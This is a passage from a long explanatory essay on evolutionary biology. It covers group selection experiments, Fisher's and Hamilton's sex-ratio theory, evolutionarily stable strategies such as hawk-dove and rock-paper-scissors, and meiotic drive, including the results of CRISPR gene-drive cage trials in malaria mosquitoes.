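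The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine rounds, which Wade attributed to individual selection. Part of the cause was a change in cannibalism, since a beetle gains a meal by eating its neighbours' eggs but reduces the population's supply of offspring. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that, after nine rounds, populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Selection for large size therefore mostly prevented the collapse seen in the controls, rather than making populations much larger than they had been at the start.

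The beetles responded so strongly for two reasons. Wade founded each new population from a single old one, whereas the early models pooled the survivors of all groups and redistributed them at random, which erases most of the differences between groups. Those models also assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to a trait, but beetle numbers depend partly on how individuals affect one another, and selection on a group can favour combinations that work well together. Goodnight tested this in 1990 by selecting whole communities of two beetle species. When he separated the species, the differences between his selected lines disappeared. When he paired a selected strain with an unselected strain of the other species, the differences in emigration rate returned but those in population size did not, so the two species' numbers had depended on the particular strains living together.

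Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied the same principle to poultry. Crowded laying hens peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the injuries. A breeder who keeps the best layers may be keeping birds that lay well by harming their cage-mates. Starting from a line of White Leghorns in 1982, Muir housed hens that shared a father together in one cage, and kept or rejected each such family as a whole. He maintained an unselected line in single-bird cages for comparison.

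Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, when it was 9.1% among the unselected hens living alone. Most of the improvement came by the third generation. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mainly because more hens lived to lay. The University of New England's lecture *response to selection* describes a further line bred from the individual hens that laid the most eggs, but its mortality chart labels that line "commercial". Muir compared his hens with unselected birds, so his results don't show how badly selection on individual hens would have done in the same cages.

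Both experiments show that groups can have the heritable differences that selection between them needs, but not that wild groups survive or die out at the required rate. Wade and Muir chose which groups would reproduce, prevented migration and replaced failed groups immediately. Muir's cages also held sisters or half-sisters, so Hamilton's rule would predict a strong response. The beetle controls may be closer to what happens in nature, where nobody chooses between groups, and their number of adults fell by three quarters.

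*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* (Eldakar and Gallup, 2011) measured the opposing pressures within and between groups of water striders, without selective breeding. Within a pool, aggressive males do better than restrained ones, although they harm females. Over three weeks, the calmer laboratory pools produced three times as many adults as the most aggressive pools, whose populations barely grew. Across all the pools, selection seemed to favour intermediate aggression.

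In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), Marín, Clark and colleagues counted 280 studies supporting selection at several levels, 100 of them from the field. "Support" means only that researchers explicitly measured selection at different levels, and it includes cases where individual selection was stronger. In the 25 studies that used contextual analysis, selection on groups and on individuals was of comparable strength, though Marín and colleagues acknowledge that journals tend to publish positive results. The old view that group selection is negligible looks too strong, but these figures don't show that group selection usually protects a population when it conflicts with selection on individuals.

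### Species that last

A commenter on the forum post *group selection update* observes that the usual objection to group selection hardly applies to selection between species. The objection is that gene flow from migration swamps differences between groups, but species exchange few or no genes. Species prone to destroying themselves should therefore disappear, leaving those that are less prone.

Leonard Nunney developed this idea as lineage selection, with sex as his main example. A female that reproduces without males can have twice as many daughters, so an asexual mutant can quickly take over a sexual species. If asexual species adapt more slowly and die out sooner, the sexual species that remain will be those in which such mutants seldom arise. Selection between species has then favoured an obstacle to the mutation, so selection within the surviving species has had no such mutants to favour.

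Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled competing species in which selfishness evolves. A species whose members put much effort into fighting over breeding sites has fewer offspring, so a competitor that fights less can drive it out well before it would have died out alone. In their simulations of many species, the surviving communities were much less selfish than the initial ones. Selfishness still evolved within each species through individual selection, but the communities changed because the species worst affected by it had disappeared.

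Suppose that 50 species each have a 1% chance of extinction per thousand years, that another 50 have a 0.1% chance, and that no new species form. After 200,000 years, about 48 species remain, 41 of them from the safer group. This selection between species makes self-destruction look rarer than it is, because biologists mostly study survivors. It does not protect a species in which a harmful gene has already begun to spread. It is also too slow and acts on too few species to assemble an intricate organ piece by piece, which fits the claim in *Evolving to Extinction* that nobody has found a complex adaptation that serves only to preserve a species.

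### Noise, and binding competitors together

According to a toy-model argument from 2026, chance can also protect long-run strategies within a species. In a population of N individuals, chance outweighs fitness differences much smaller than about 1/N. A trait that lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.1% is almost unaffected by selection in a population of 100, but not in one of 100,000. In the smaller population, the trait may persist long enough for its lineage to gain a rare, larger benefit.

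The argument's main example is a tribe that chooses between two homes. In the Gardens, its numbers multiply by 10 each generation, but there is a 1% chance each generation that everyone dies. On the Heath, its numbers multiply by 1.1 every generation. Expected growth per generation is higher in the Gardens, at a factor of 9.9 compared with 1.1, but a tribe that stays there lasts 100 generations on average and is certain to die out eventually. Over a long enough period, only tribes on the Heath survive.

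That outcome depends on the plague striking each tribe as a whole. If it struck individuals independently, the Gardens would win for good. The outcome also depends on the tribes not competing for space. In a mixed population held at a million, Garden-dwellers starting as half the population would displace the last Heath-dweller in about six generations, probably long before the first plague. With these numbers, separation between groups rescues the cautious strategy, but noise does not.

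In the second half of the argument, groups play the prisoner's dilemma in separate patches. If cooperating patches thrive, their members may lose the ability to defect altogether, and may also evolve ways to exclude outsiders and suppress cheats. Once the members of a patch can reproduce only together, selection acts between whole patches, and the patch has become an individual. The author says this can happen in principle, calls the derivation heuristic, and thinks that dramatic cases in which the long run overrides individual interests are uncommon in biology.

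In Price's equation, joint reproduction removes the within-group term, because no member can gain a larger share of the next generation than its partners. Animal bodies come close to this because their cells descend from one fertilised egg and pass on genes only through eggs or sperm. *Evolving to Extinction* points out that multicellular life depends on powerful mechanisms that stop the cells from evolving on their own. When those mechanisms fail, the cells that divide fastest spread through the body as cancer and usually die with it.

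## Sex ratios, contests and stable equilibria (1967–1982)

The near-equal numbers of sons and daughters in most species counted against group selection. They also show how a population can settle in a state that is bad for it. A type that does well because it is rare spreads until it is no longer rare, and the population then stays at that mix whether or not the mix is good for it. Between 1967 and 1982, W. D. Hamilton, John Maynard Smith and others developed this idea using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

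### Why half of all offspring are male

One male can father the offspring of several females, so a population would usually grow faster if it produced fewer males. Yudkowsky's essay on Read the Sequences compares two groups on opposite sides of a mountain. In group A every mother bears two sons and two daughters, and in group B every mother bears one son and three daughters. Counting the descendants of a single mother through her daughters gives:

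| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 4 | 4 |
| Grandchildren | 2 × 4 = 8 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Great-grandchildren | 4 × 4 = 16 | 9 × 4 = 36 |

Group B has 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. Fisher explained in 1930 why species don't evolve toward Group B's sex ratio. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If males are scarcer than females, the average male has more children than the average female.

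Suppose that N mothers bear k children each, that a share m* of the children are sons, and that these children go on to produce G grandchildren. The N·k·m* sons father all G of them, so the average son has G/(N·k·m*) children. The average daughter has G/(N·k·(1 − m*)). Now add one mutant mother whose own share of sons is m. She has k·m sons and k·(1 − m) daughters. Multiplying these by the averages, and dropping the factor G/N because it is the same for every mother, gives her score:

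w = (1 − m)/(1 − m*) + m/m*.

A mother who bears the same proportion of sons as everyone else always scores 2. When 10% of the population's offspring are sons, a mother who bears only sons scores 10.

| Sons in the population | All-son mother | All-daughter mother | Typical mother | Daughters per typical mother of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
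| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Increasing m changes the score at a rate of 1/m* − 1/(1 − m*). This rate is positive when sons make up less than half of the population's offspring and negative when they make up more, so selection moves the population toward one half from either side. At one half, every mother scores 2 whatever the sexes of her children, so selection no longer favours either sex.

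If there are always enough males to fertilise the females, a population that moves from 10% sons to 50% goes from multiplying 3.6-fold each generation to doubling. The typical mother's score stays at 2. The number of grandchildren, G, cancels out of the score, just as population size cancels out of the frequency rule, so the slower growth does not affect which mothers' genes spread.

Fisher's principle, in its exact form, is that parents as a whole spend equal effort on the two sexes. If a son took half as much effort to raise as a daughter, twice as many sons as daughters would be born. The principle holds even when some males mate with several females and others with none. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) describes bark beetles in which a successful male attracts several females to a chamber he has cut in the wood. Many other males apparently die without mating, yet half of the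 young are male. A beetle mother's son is more likely than her daughter to leave no offspring, but sons and daughters leave the same number on average.

### When brothers compete for mates

Fisher's argument assumes that each son competes for mates with the males of the whole population. Hamilton pointed out that many small wasps and mites mate where they hatch. In his model, n females lay their eggs on one host, such as a fly pupa. The young mate among themselves, and only the mated daughters fly off to find new hosts. A mother's extra sons therefore take many of their matings from their own brothers, while extra daughters give her sons more mates.

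Hamilton measured a mother's fitness as the number of her daughters plus the number of females that her sons inseminate. Let every clutch be the same size, let one mother's share of sons be x, and let the other n − 1 mothers' share be x*. Measured in clutches, the host produces S = x + (n − 1)·x* sons and n − S daughters. The first mother's sons obtain a fraction x/S of the matings, so her fitness is

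W = (1 − x) + (x/S)·(n − S) = 1 − 2x + n·x/S.

A small change in x stops mattering when −2 + n(n − 1)·x*/S² = 0. At a resting point she does the same as everyone else, so x = x* and S = n·x*, which gives

x* = (n − 1)/(2n).

The share of sons is one quarter with two mothers per host and one third with three, and it approaches Fisher's one half as the number of mothers increases. With a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean just enough sons to fertilise their sisters. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood of about 14 contains one male, who mates with his sisters inside their mother and usually dies before birth.

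The case of two mothers shows how this result relates to selection between groups. Suppose some mothers bear one quarter sons and others one half. The formula for W gives these scores:

| Mother's share of sons | Partner bears one quarter | Partner bears one half |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| One half | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When the two types share a host, the mother with more sons does better than her partner, by 1.33 to 1.17. But against either type of partner, the one-quarter type scores a sixth of a point more than the other type would, so if mothers pair up at random it spreads at any frequency. In terms of Price's equation, selection within shared hosts favours sons, while selection between hosts favours daughters, because hosts with fewer sons send out more mated females. Frank (1986), in *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios*, used that equation to derive sex ratios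 for divided populations.

Hamilton noted with pleasure that the outcome lies exactly halfway between the two extremes. Two mothers would together score 4 if they bore almost no sons and 2 if half their offspring were sons. They score 3 when a quarter are sons. Selection between hosts therefore recovers half of what free competition among mothers would lose.

Hamilton compared the theory with experiments H. G. Wylie published in 1966 on *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Control females produced 20% sons. Females that met other females on the host, and could tell that it already held eggs, produced 59%. The change is in the predicted direction but too large, since the formula never gives more than 50% sons. Hamilton thought his model was too simple for a detailed check, and noted that Wylie's stock had not been recently collected from the wild.

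The formula is also only approximate for wasps, whose unfertilised eggs become males. In Hamilton's computer simulation of this form of inheritance, with two mothers per host, the unbeatable share of sons was between 0.205 and 0.215, below the formula's 0.25, and he could not explain why. Inbreeding is the likely reason, because a female who mates with her brother is more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. Taylor and Bulmer later derived the equilibrium for both forms of inheritance in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (1980).

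Support for the basic prediction has since grown. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* reports that organisms from malaria parasites to fig wasps adjust their sex ratios to the number of competing mothers (n). Fig wasps suit such tests well because the mothers die inside the fig. Researchers can therefore find n by counting the dead mothers, as *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains.

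How the animals make the adjustment is less certain, and some may use crude rules. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2015) reports that in five species, mothers killed after one hour of laying had 66–70% sons, compared with 14–21% for mothers that laid for their whole lives. Fig wasps lay most of their sons first, so if crowded mothers each lay fewer eggs, the share of sons will rise without any mother counting her rivals.

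In *Transgenerational cues about local mate competition affect offspring sex ratios*, Duncan, Marinosci and colleagues (2023) placed spider mites on leaf patches either alone or in groups of 15. The mites produced the same sex ratio in both settings. But when their daughters all laid eggs alone, those whose mothers had also been alone produced a smaller share of sons. A mother's surroundings are a useful guide for her daughters only if crowding tends to persist from one generation to the next.

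### Contests and the evolutionarily stable strategy

Animals of the same species often settle disputes by displays or trials of strength, without using their most dangerous weapons. In 1956 the zoologist Julian Huxley gave the usual explanation, that serious fighting "would militate against the survival of the species". Maynard Smith and George Price argued in 1973 that selection on individuals could produce this restraint. If most animals fight by the rules but retaliate when an opponent escalates, an animal that escalates too readily is likely to be injured.

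Their argument needed a test for whether rare alternatives could displace a common strategy. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, set it out. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff, measured in reproductive success, of playing strategy J against an opponent who plays I. Strategy I is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every alternative J either

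- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant meets almost only players of I, so the first condition is usually enough to keep it rare. If the mutant does equally well in those meetings, the outcome depends on its few meetings with other mutants, and the second condition requires players of I to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. Fisher's sex ratio of one half is stable for a similar reason. Mutant mothers who bear only sons do as well as everyone else at first, but their sons push the share of males slightly above one half, and a son then yields fewer grandchildren on average than a daughter.

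Maynard Smith credited Hamilton, and Robert MacArthur's 1965 work on sex ratios, with ideas very similar to his own. Richard Lewontin had applied game theory to evolution quite differently in 1961, treating each species as a player against nature that chose the strategy with the best chance of survival in the worst conditions. Maynard Smith objected that this tacitly assumed group selection.

The best-known example of an ESS is the hawk-dove game. Two animals of one species dispute a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury costs C. A dove displays, but retreats if its opponent attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and two doves share the resource or win it equally often. With V = 2 and C = 4 the payoffs, added to the offspring an animal would have had anyway, are:

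| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

If h is the share of hawks, a hawk's average payoff is −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h and a dove's is 1 − h. Hawks do better when h is below one half and doves do better when it is above, so the population settles at half hawks. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general result that the hawk share is V/C whenever the cost of injury, C, exceeds the value of the resource, V.

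The mean payoff is h(2 − 3h) + (1 − h)² = 1 − 2h², which is 1 when everyone is a dove and 0.5 at the equilibrium. Injuries account for the difference of half a point per animal, because a quarter of all meetings at the equilibrium are between two hawks, and in each of these one hawk loses 4 points. Every animal would be better off in a population of doves, but a single hawk in that population would score 2 while its neighbours scored 1.

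The same equilibrium can consist of individuals who each fight half the time. This mixed strategy is an ESS by the second condition. Every strategy scores 0.5 against it, but against an alternative that fights with probability q, the mixed strategy scores 2(q − ½)² more than the alternative scores against itself. This difference is positive for every q except ½.

Maynard Smith analysed an even more wasteful contest, in which two animals display until one gives up, and both lose more fitness the longer the contest lasts. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a rival prepared to wait slightly longer would win. If the prize is worth v, the ESS is to wait for a random time x with probability density (1/v)·e^(−x/v), so that most waits are short and a few are very long. The average payoff is zero, because the two contestants' combined losses equal, on average, the value of the prize. The group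 would do best if everyone waited for only a very short random time, which would leave an average payoff close to v/2.

Selection on individuals can also remove this waste. If both animals can tell which arrived first, they can follow the rule "persist if you were first, leave at once if you were second". An animal that follows this rule averages v/2, and Maynard Smith showed that the rule is stable and can replace random waiting, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. In Hans Kummer's experiments with hamadryas baboons, a male who had watched another male form a bond with a female did not challenge him. When Kummer swapped the males' roles, using a different female, the other male held back.

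The opposite rule, in which the first arrival always leaves, is just as stable in the model. A population can therefore have several stable equilibria, and the one it reaches depends on where it starts.

### Fixed points and what selection takes as given

A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. A mix of types is a fixed point if the frequency rule produces the same mix in the next generation. A prediction that influences its own outcome can have a fixed point in the same sense.

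The hawk-dove game has three fixed points: no hawks, half hawks and all hawks. The first and last are fixed only because parents produce copies of themselves, so an absent type stays absent. A single hawk among doves, or a single dove among hawks, starts the population moving toward half hawks, the only stable fixed point.

In Svensson and Connallon's formula, the slope of the mean payoff has two parts. Replacing one dove with a hawk, while the rest of the population stays the same, changes that individual's payoff by (2 − 3h) − (1 − h) = 1 − 2h. As h rises, hawks lose payoff at a rate of 3 and doves at a rate of 1, an average of 1 + 2h. The slope is the gain minus this loss:

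(1 − 2h) − (1 + 2h) = −4h.

When the proportion of hawks, h, is one quarter, the individual's gain from playing hawk is +0.5 and the loss spread over the population is −1.5, both per unit of h. Hawks still spread because the individual gain is positive. They stop spreading at h = 0.5, where that gain is zero, although any further increase in h would still lower the mean payoff at a rate of 2 per unit of h. Maximising the mean payoff would instead reduce h to 0.

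The loss is a fixed-point effect, meaning an effect that a trait has only through its own prevalence. These effects change the payoffs that later generations face, and so help determine where a population stops changing. But in each generation selection favours whichever type does well against the current mix, however much its spread will change that mix. In Fisher's problem, the best reply to a population with 10% sons is to bear only sons. If every mother did this at once, there would be no daughters and the species would end with that generation. The species survives because the gene for bearing only sons spreads gradually, and its advantage shrinks as it spreads. A driving sex chromosome is not limited in this way, because its advantage does not shrink as females become scarce.

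### Populations that never settle

Gradual change does not always lead to a fixed point. In the rock-paper-scissors example of the replicator equation, equal shares of the three types are a fixed point, but a population that starts elsewhere circles that point forever because the product of the three shares stays constant.

With separate generations the population moves away from the fixed point. Give each type 1 + f offspring, where f is its growth rate in that example. Mean fitness is 1, so each generation multiplies the product of the shares by

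(1 + f_rock)·(1 + f_paper)·(1 + f_scissors).

These three factors always add up to 3, so their product is below 1 unless all three equal 1. The product of the shares therefore shrinks every generation, and the mix becomes more and more lopsided. Near the centre, the population completes a circuit in about 12 generations and ends it 5.6 times as far from the centre as it started. The types overshoot because each generation reproduces according to the old mix, but its offspring live in a new one.

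In a real population, one type would eventually become so rare that chance removed it. If rock disappeared, scissors would then eliminate paper, even though a fixed point with all three types had existed all along.

In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, John Haigh proved that a game with two basic strategies always has an ESS, except in trivial cases where the choice of strategy makes no difference. A game with three may have none, and a simulated population playing such a game cycled without settling. Maynard Smith added that every game he and his colleagues had regarded as a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS.

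Biologists later found a likely exception in side-blotched lizards. Orange-throated males hold large territories and drive off blue-throated males, but cannot watch all of their females. Yellow-throated males resemble females and slip in to mate. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely, which keeps yellow-throated males away. Sinervo and Lively tracked the three colours from 1990 to 1995 and saw their frequencies complete about one cycle, which is too little to tell whether the cycling is permanent or slowly dying out.

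### Strategies that are never a best reply

Dekel and Scotchmer (1992), in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, showed that in a population that never settles, selection may fail to remove a strategy that is always inferior to something else. They added a fourth strategy, D, to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win yields 2.35 offspring, a draw 1 and a loss 0. D gets 1.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while the others get 0.1 against D.

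D is not the best reply to any population. A player who chose rock, paper or scissors at random would average 3.35/3, or about 1.117, against any of those three, and 0.1 against D. D scores less in both cases. In every possible mix, the three strategies therefore average more than D, so at least one of them must score more than D.

D survives because a type spreads whenever it earns more than the population's average. Suppose that nearly everyone plays rock. The average is close to 1, paper earns almost 2.35, and D earns about 1.1. Paper grows much faster than D, but it is too rare to raise the average much, so D grows too. Later paper takes over, scissors becomes the rare winner, and D is above average again. As in the simpler game, the population spirals outward and spends much of its time with one or two types dominant. When only two of rock, paper and scissors are common, the average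 is at most about 1.09, below D's 1.1. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that D's share goes to zero only if rock, paper and scissors begin in exactly equal proportions.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that frequencies change in large steps. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang showed that strategies like D die out when frequencies change continuously. With these payoffs, the population then spirals inward toward equal shares, where the mean is 1.117 and D is below average. The second assumption is that offspring inherit a single fixed strategy. If they can inherit a mixed one, such as choosing among the three at random, its carriers always outreproduce D and eventually replace it. How often real organisms meet both conditions is an open question, but the example refutes the general claim that selection always eliminates whatever is never best.

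In their second example, Dekel and Scotchmer replaced the inherited choice of rock, paper or scissors with an inherited rule to play the best reply to last generation's population. Players with this rule do not drive out D. They all switch from rock to paper together, so they draw whenever they meet one another and never get the 2.35 that paper would have earned against last generation's rock. When they make up half of the population and D the other half, they average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. D averages 0.5 × 1.1, which is also 0.55. If either type grows beyond half, it does worse than the other, so the two coexist indefinitely. A player who chose among rock, paper and scissors at random would average about 0.61 in the same population.

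## Genes that cheat inheritance (1967 onward)

In the examples so far, a gene has become more common only by helping its carriers reproduce more than their competitors. Sexual inheritance gives genes another way to spread. Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one at random to each offspring. If the copies are different alleles, each reaches half of the offspring on average.

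A driving gene passes to more than half of the offspring of a parent that carries one copy. Biologists call this meiotic drive, after meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Many driving genes disable sperm that carry the rival allele.

Suppose that an individual with one copy of a driver passes it to a share d of its offspring, and that the driver reduces its number of offspring by a fraction c. While the driver is rare, almost every copy is in an individual of this kind. Compared with the ordinary allele, its numbers therefore change each generation by a factor of

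2d·(1 − c).

With fair inheritance, d is one half, and any reduction in carriers' offspring makes the factor less than 1. But if d is 0.9, a gene that reduces its carriers' offspring by 40% has a factor of 1.08, so it still spreads by 8% a generation.

### Hamilton's driving Y chromosome

In mammals and many insects, females have two X chromosomes, while males have an X and a Y. A father passes his Y only to his sons. Hamilton imagined a mutant Y whose sperm always reach the egg first, so that a carrier has only sons, all of whom carry the mutant.

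Suppose that F females mate at random and have eight offspring each, and that a share y of the males carry the mutant. The next generation then contains

- 8·F·y sons with the mutant Y;
- 4·F·(1 − y) sons with the ordinary Y;
- 4·F·(1 − y) daughters.

The odds that a male carries the mutant, y/(1 − y), double every generation, and the number of females is multiplied by 4(1 − y). Starting with one carrier in 1,000 males gives:

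| Generation | Carriers' share of males | Daughters per female | Sons per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.88 | 4.12 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 1.98 | 6.02 |
| 11 | 67.2% | 1.31 | 6.69 |
| 12 | 80.4% | 0.78 | 7.22 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 0.12 | 7.88 |

The number of females starts to fall once carriers exceed 75% of males, which takes about 12 generations. If crowding had held the population at 1,000 females until then, none would be left by generation 17. With unlimited growth, the same population would reach more than a billion females by generation 12 but would still have none by generation 21. In Hamilton's example, each female had only two offspring, so the population shrank from the start, and the expected number of females fell below one in the 15th generation.

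Fisher's principle does not stop the mutant Y from spreading, even though daughters leave far more offspring than sons on average as females grow scarce. A male never passes his Y to his daughters, so they add no copies of it, however many children they have. The shortage of females also reduces the matings of all males equally, whichever Y they carry. The mutant therefore keeps its twofold advantage until the last female has mated.

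A driving X, which makes its male carriers father only daughters, spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because an X chromosome spends only a third of its generations in males. At first it makes the population grow faster, because more females bear young. It harms the population once there are too few males to fertilise all the females. In Hamilton's example, where each male could fertilise two females, some females went unmated from generation 27.

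### Caged populations that drivers destroyed

Lyttle (1977), in *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems. I*, tested Hamilton's prediction on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The species had no known driving Y, so he used males whose Y was joined to a chromosome carrying a driver called Segregation Distorter. These males had only sons. When Lyttle caged them with ordinary flies, they became more common until there were too few females, and the populations generally died out within about seven generations.

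The males with the joined chromosomes were usually two to four times as fit as ordinary males. A threefold advantage multiplies the odds of carrying a driver about 2,200-fold in seven generations. Lyttle's fitness estimates did not depend on the driver's starting frequency or on when he took his samples, which supports Hamilton's assumption of a constant advantage. But the driver was less successful against wild-type populations that already contained genes that suppressed it.

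A driving X can also destroy a population, though females' mating habits affect whether it does. For *Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010), Tom Price, Greg Hurst and Nina Wedell bred populations of another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, that carried a driving X. Females could mate with only one male in some populations and with several in others. According to the University of Liverpool's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*, five of the 12 single-mating populations ran out of males and died out over 15 generations. None of the multiple-mating populations did, and the driver was much rarer in them.

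Multiple mating works against the driver because the driver kills sperm that carry a Y, leaving the male with half the normal number. If a female mates only with him and has eight young, all eight receive his driving X, whereas an ordinary father would pass his X to four. If she also mates with an ordinary male, and the two males fertilise eggs in proportion to their sperm, the carrier fathers a third of the brood, all of whom get his X. The ordinary male fathers two thirds, but only half of those get his X, so his X also reaches a third of the brood. The driver then has no advantage, and any further harm to carriers makes it rarer.

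Researchers have since built drivers that attack a gene instead of a rival's sperm. *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues, 2018) describes one in *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that transmits malaria. The driver disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that females need to develop normally, and copies itself onto the partner chromosome. Females with two copies of the driver cannot bite and lay no eggs, but males with two copies are fertile.

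Males with one copy of the driver had normal fertility and passed it to 96% of their young, nearly twice the usual 50%. Females with one copy had about half the usual number of young but passed the driver to 99% of them, so they passed on about as many copies as they would have under normal inheritance. Averaged over the sexes, these figures imply that the driver's frequency would rise by about 45% a generation while it was rare.

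Kyrou and colleagues started two cages with 600 mosquitoes each, including 150 males with one copy of the driver, so its starting frequency was 12.5%. Each new generation came from 650 randomly chosen eggs. The driver reached every mosquito by generation 7 in one cage and by generation 11 in the other, and in the following generation neither population produced any eggs. In the slower cage, the driver had stayed at 65–70% for several generations, which was within the range their simulations predicted.

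Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in cages about 300 times as large, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and could swarm before mating. All four populations with the driver died out 245 to 311 days after its release, while two populations without it kept reproducing. The number of eggs did not clearly fall until the driver's frequency had passed 90%, so someone tracking only egg counts would have had little warning.

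*A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (Strampelli, Willis and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver that is more harmful to its carriers, sterilising females with even one copy. Copies in males can at most double in a generation, and copies in females leave none, so on average the driver cannot increase. It eliminated caged populations only because the researchers kept releasing more carriers.

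### Resistance and suppression

An earlier driver against a different mosquito fertility gene failed because mutations produced versions of the gene that still worked but that the driver could not attack. Kyrou and colleagues report that these versions were detectable by the second generation. According to the report of the *Second WIN International Conference*, the driver spread as predicted for four generations but was being lost from generation 8.

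The stretch of *doublesex* that the driver targets varies very little between mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it destroy its function. A mutation that blocks the driver but also makes females with two copies sterile has little chance of spreading. Kyrou and colleagues found a few such mutations in their cages, but none became common. They do not claim that resistance to their driver is impossible. A mutation too rare to appear among several hundred mosquitoes might well occur in a wild population of many millions.

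Resistance protects the gene or chromosome that the driver attacks, while a suppressor is a gene elsewhere that disables the driver. A driving Y creates strong selection for suppressors. When carriers make up 75% of males in the example above, the average female has seven sons and one daughter. In the next generation, each daughter will have eight children, while each son will have an average of 8/7. A carrier's eight sons will therefore give him about nine grandchildren. If he had a suppressor on another chromosome, he would have four sons and four daughters, who would give him about 37 grandchildren.

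The suppressor spreads because it produces more of the scarce sex, as Fisher's principle predicts. It also rescues the population, but this gives it no extra advantage. Hamilton pointed out that a suppressor would slow the driving Y's spread and hide its effect without completely stopping it from spreading. He also suggested that repeated suppression might explain why Y chromosomes often have little genetic activity.

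Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe this in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Over two decades, a driving X chromosome called *Paris* spread from southeast Africa to the islands of the Indian Ocean and north to Egypt. It quickly became common wherever it arrived, and most flies born there were female. Suppressors followed a few years later and restored normal sex ratios, while the driver continued into new regions.

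The same species has another driving X gene, *Dox*, whose suppressor arose from a copy of *Dox*. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) explain that the copy produces small RNA molecules that silence the original. Sex ratios in the wild therefore rarely reveal the driver. Biologists often discover such hidden drivers by crossing two populations, because some of the offspring inherit the driver without its suppressor. Presgraves and colleagues expect drive to be much more common than the known cases suggest, because researchers have mostly found drivers with conspicuous effects.

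Suppression may not arrive in time. In the example with a driving Y, a population of 1,000 females disappears within about five generations of starting to decline, so a suppressor mutation probably has to be present beforehand. Lyttle (1981), in *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems. III*, found that fly populations challenged with his all-male strain normally accumulated suppressors gradually. He also described another escape, in which flies with abnormal numbers of sex chromosomes neutralised the distortion.

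### Drivers that stay rare without suppression

The driving X in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is harder to explain. It is more than a million years old, and males that carry it have no fertile sons. Researchers have looked for suppressors since the 1940s without finding any. Yet the driving X has not replaced the ordinary X. It makes up about 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer further north, and is absent from Canada. This pattern has barely changed in 80 years.

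Multiple mating by females is one likely reason. Price, Bretman and colleagues (2014), in *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?*, tested the idea in wild flies and found that females' mating habits vary with latitude and that the difference is heritable. Holman, Price and colleagues (2015), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of polyandry and sex-linked meiotic drive*, set out the prediction that females will evolve to mate with more males when a driver invades, because that reduces the chance that a carrier fathers their young. In theory, the driver could therefore cause its own decline. But multiple mating could also vary for reasons unrelated to drive, such as how often the sexes meet.

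Other drivers stop spreading because they harm individuals with two copies. In maize, 70–83% of a carrier's seeds inherit a driving version of chromosome 10, but plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. As the driver becomes more common, more plants inherit two copies, until the losses in those plants match the gain from biased inheritance. Only about 6% of maize lines carry the driver.

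This balance cannot form if a driver, once common, harms its carriers no more than it harms everyone else. Hamilton's driving Y is such a driver, and he proposed that local extinction might limit it instead. Where individuals mate only with their neighbours, the driver would wipe out the local population, and immigrants without the driver would replace it. This is selection between groups in its simplest form, but Price, Bretman and colleagues knew of only one tentative report of a driver causing a local extinction in the wild.

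Hamilton also calculated what would happen in species whose young mate on the host where they hatch. With n mothers per host, the unbeatable share of sons for a gene on the Y is (n − 1)/n, twice the unbeatable share for mothers. Some females always remain in this model, because brothers without the driver get some of the matings. He still thought that a species in which a driving Y had taken control of the sex ratio would probably die out quickly, in which case biologists would seldom see one.

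### Would mice evolve to extinction?

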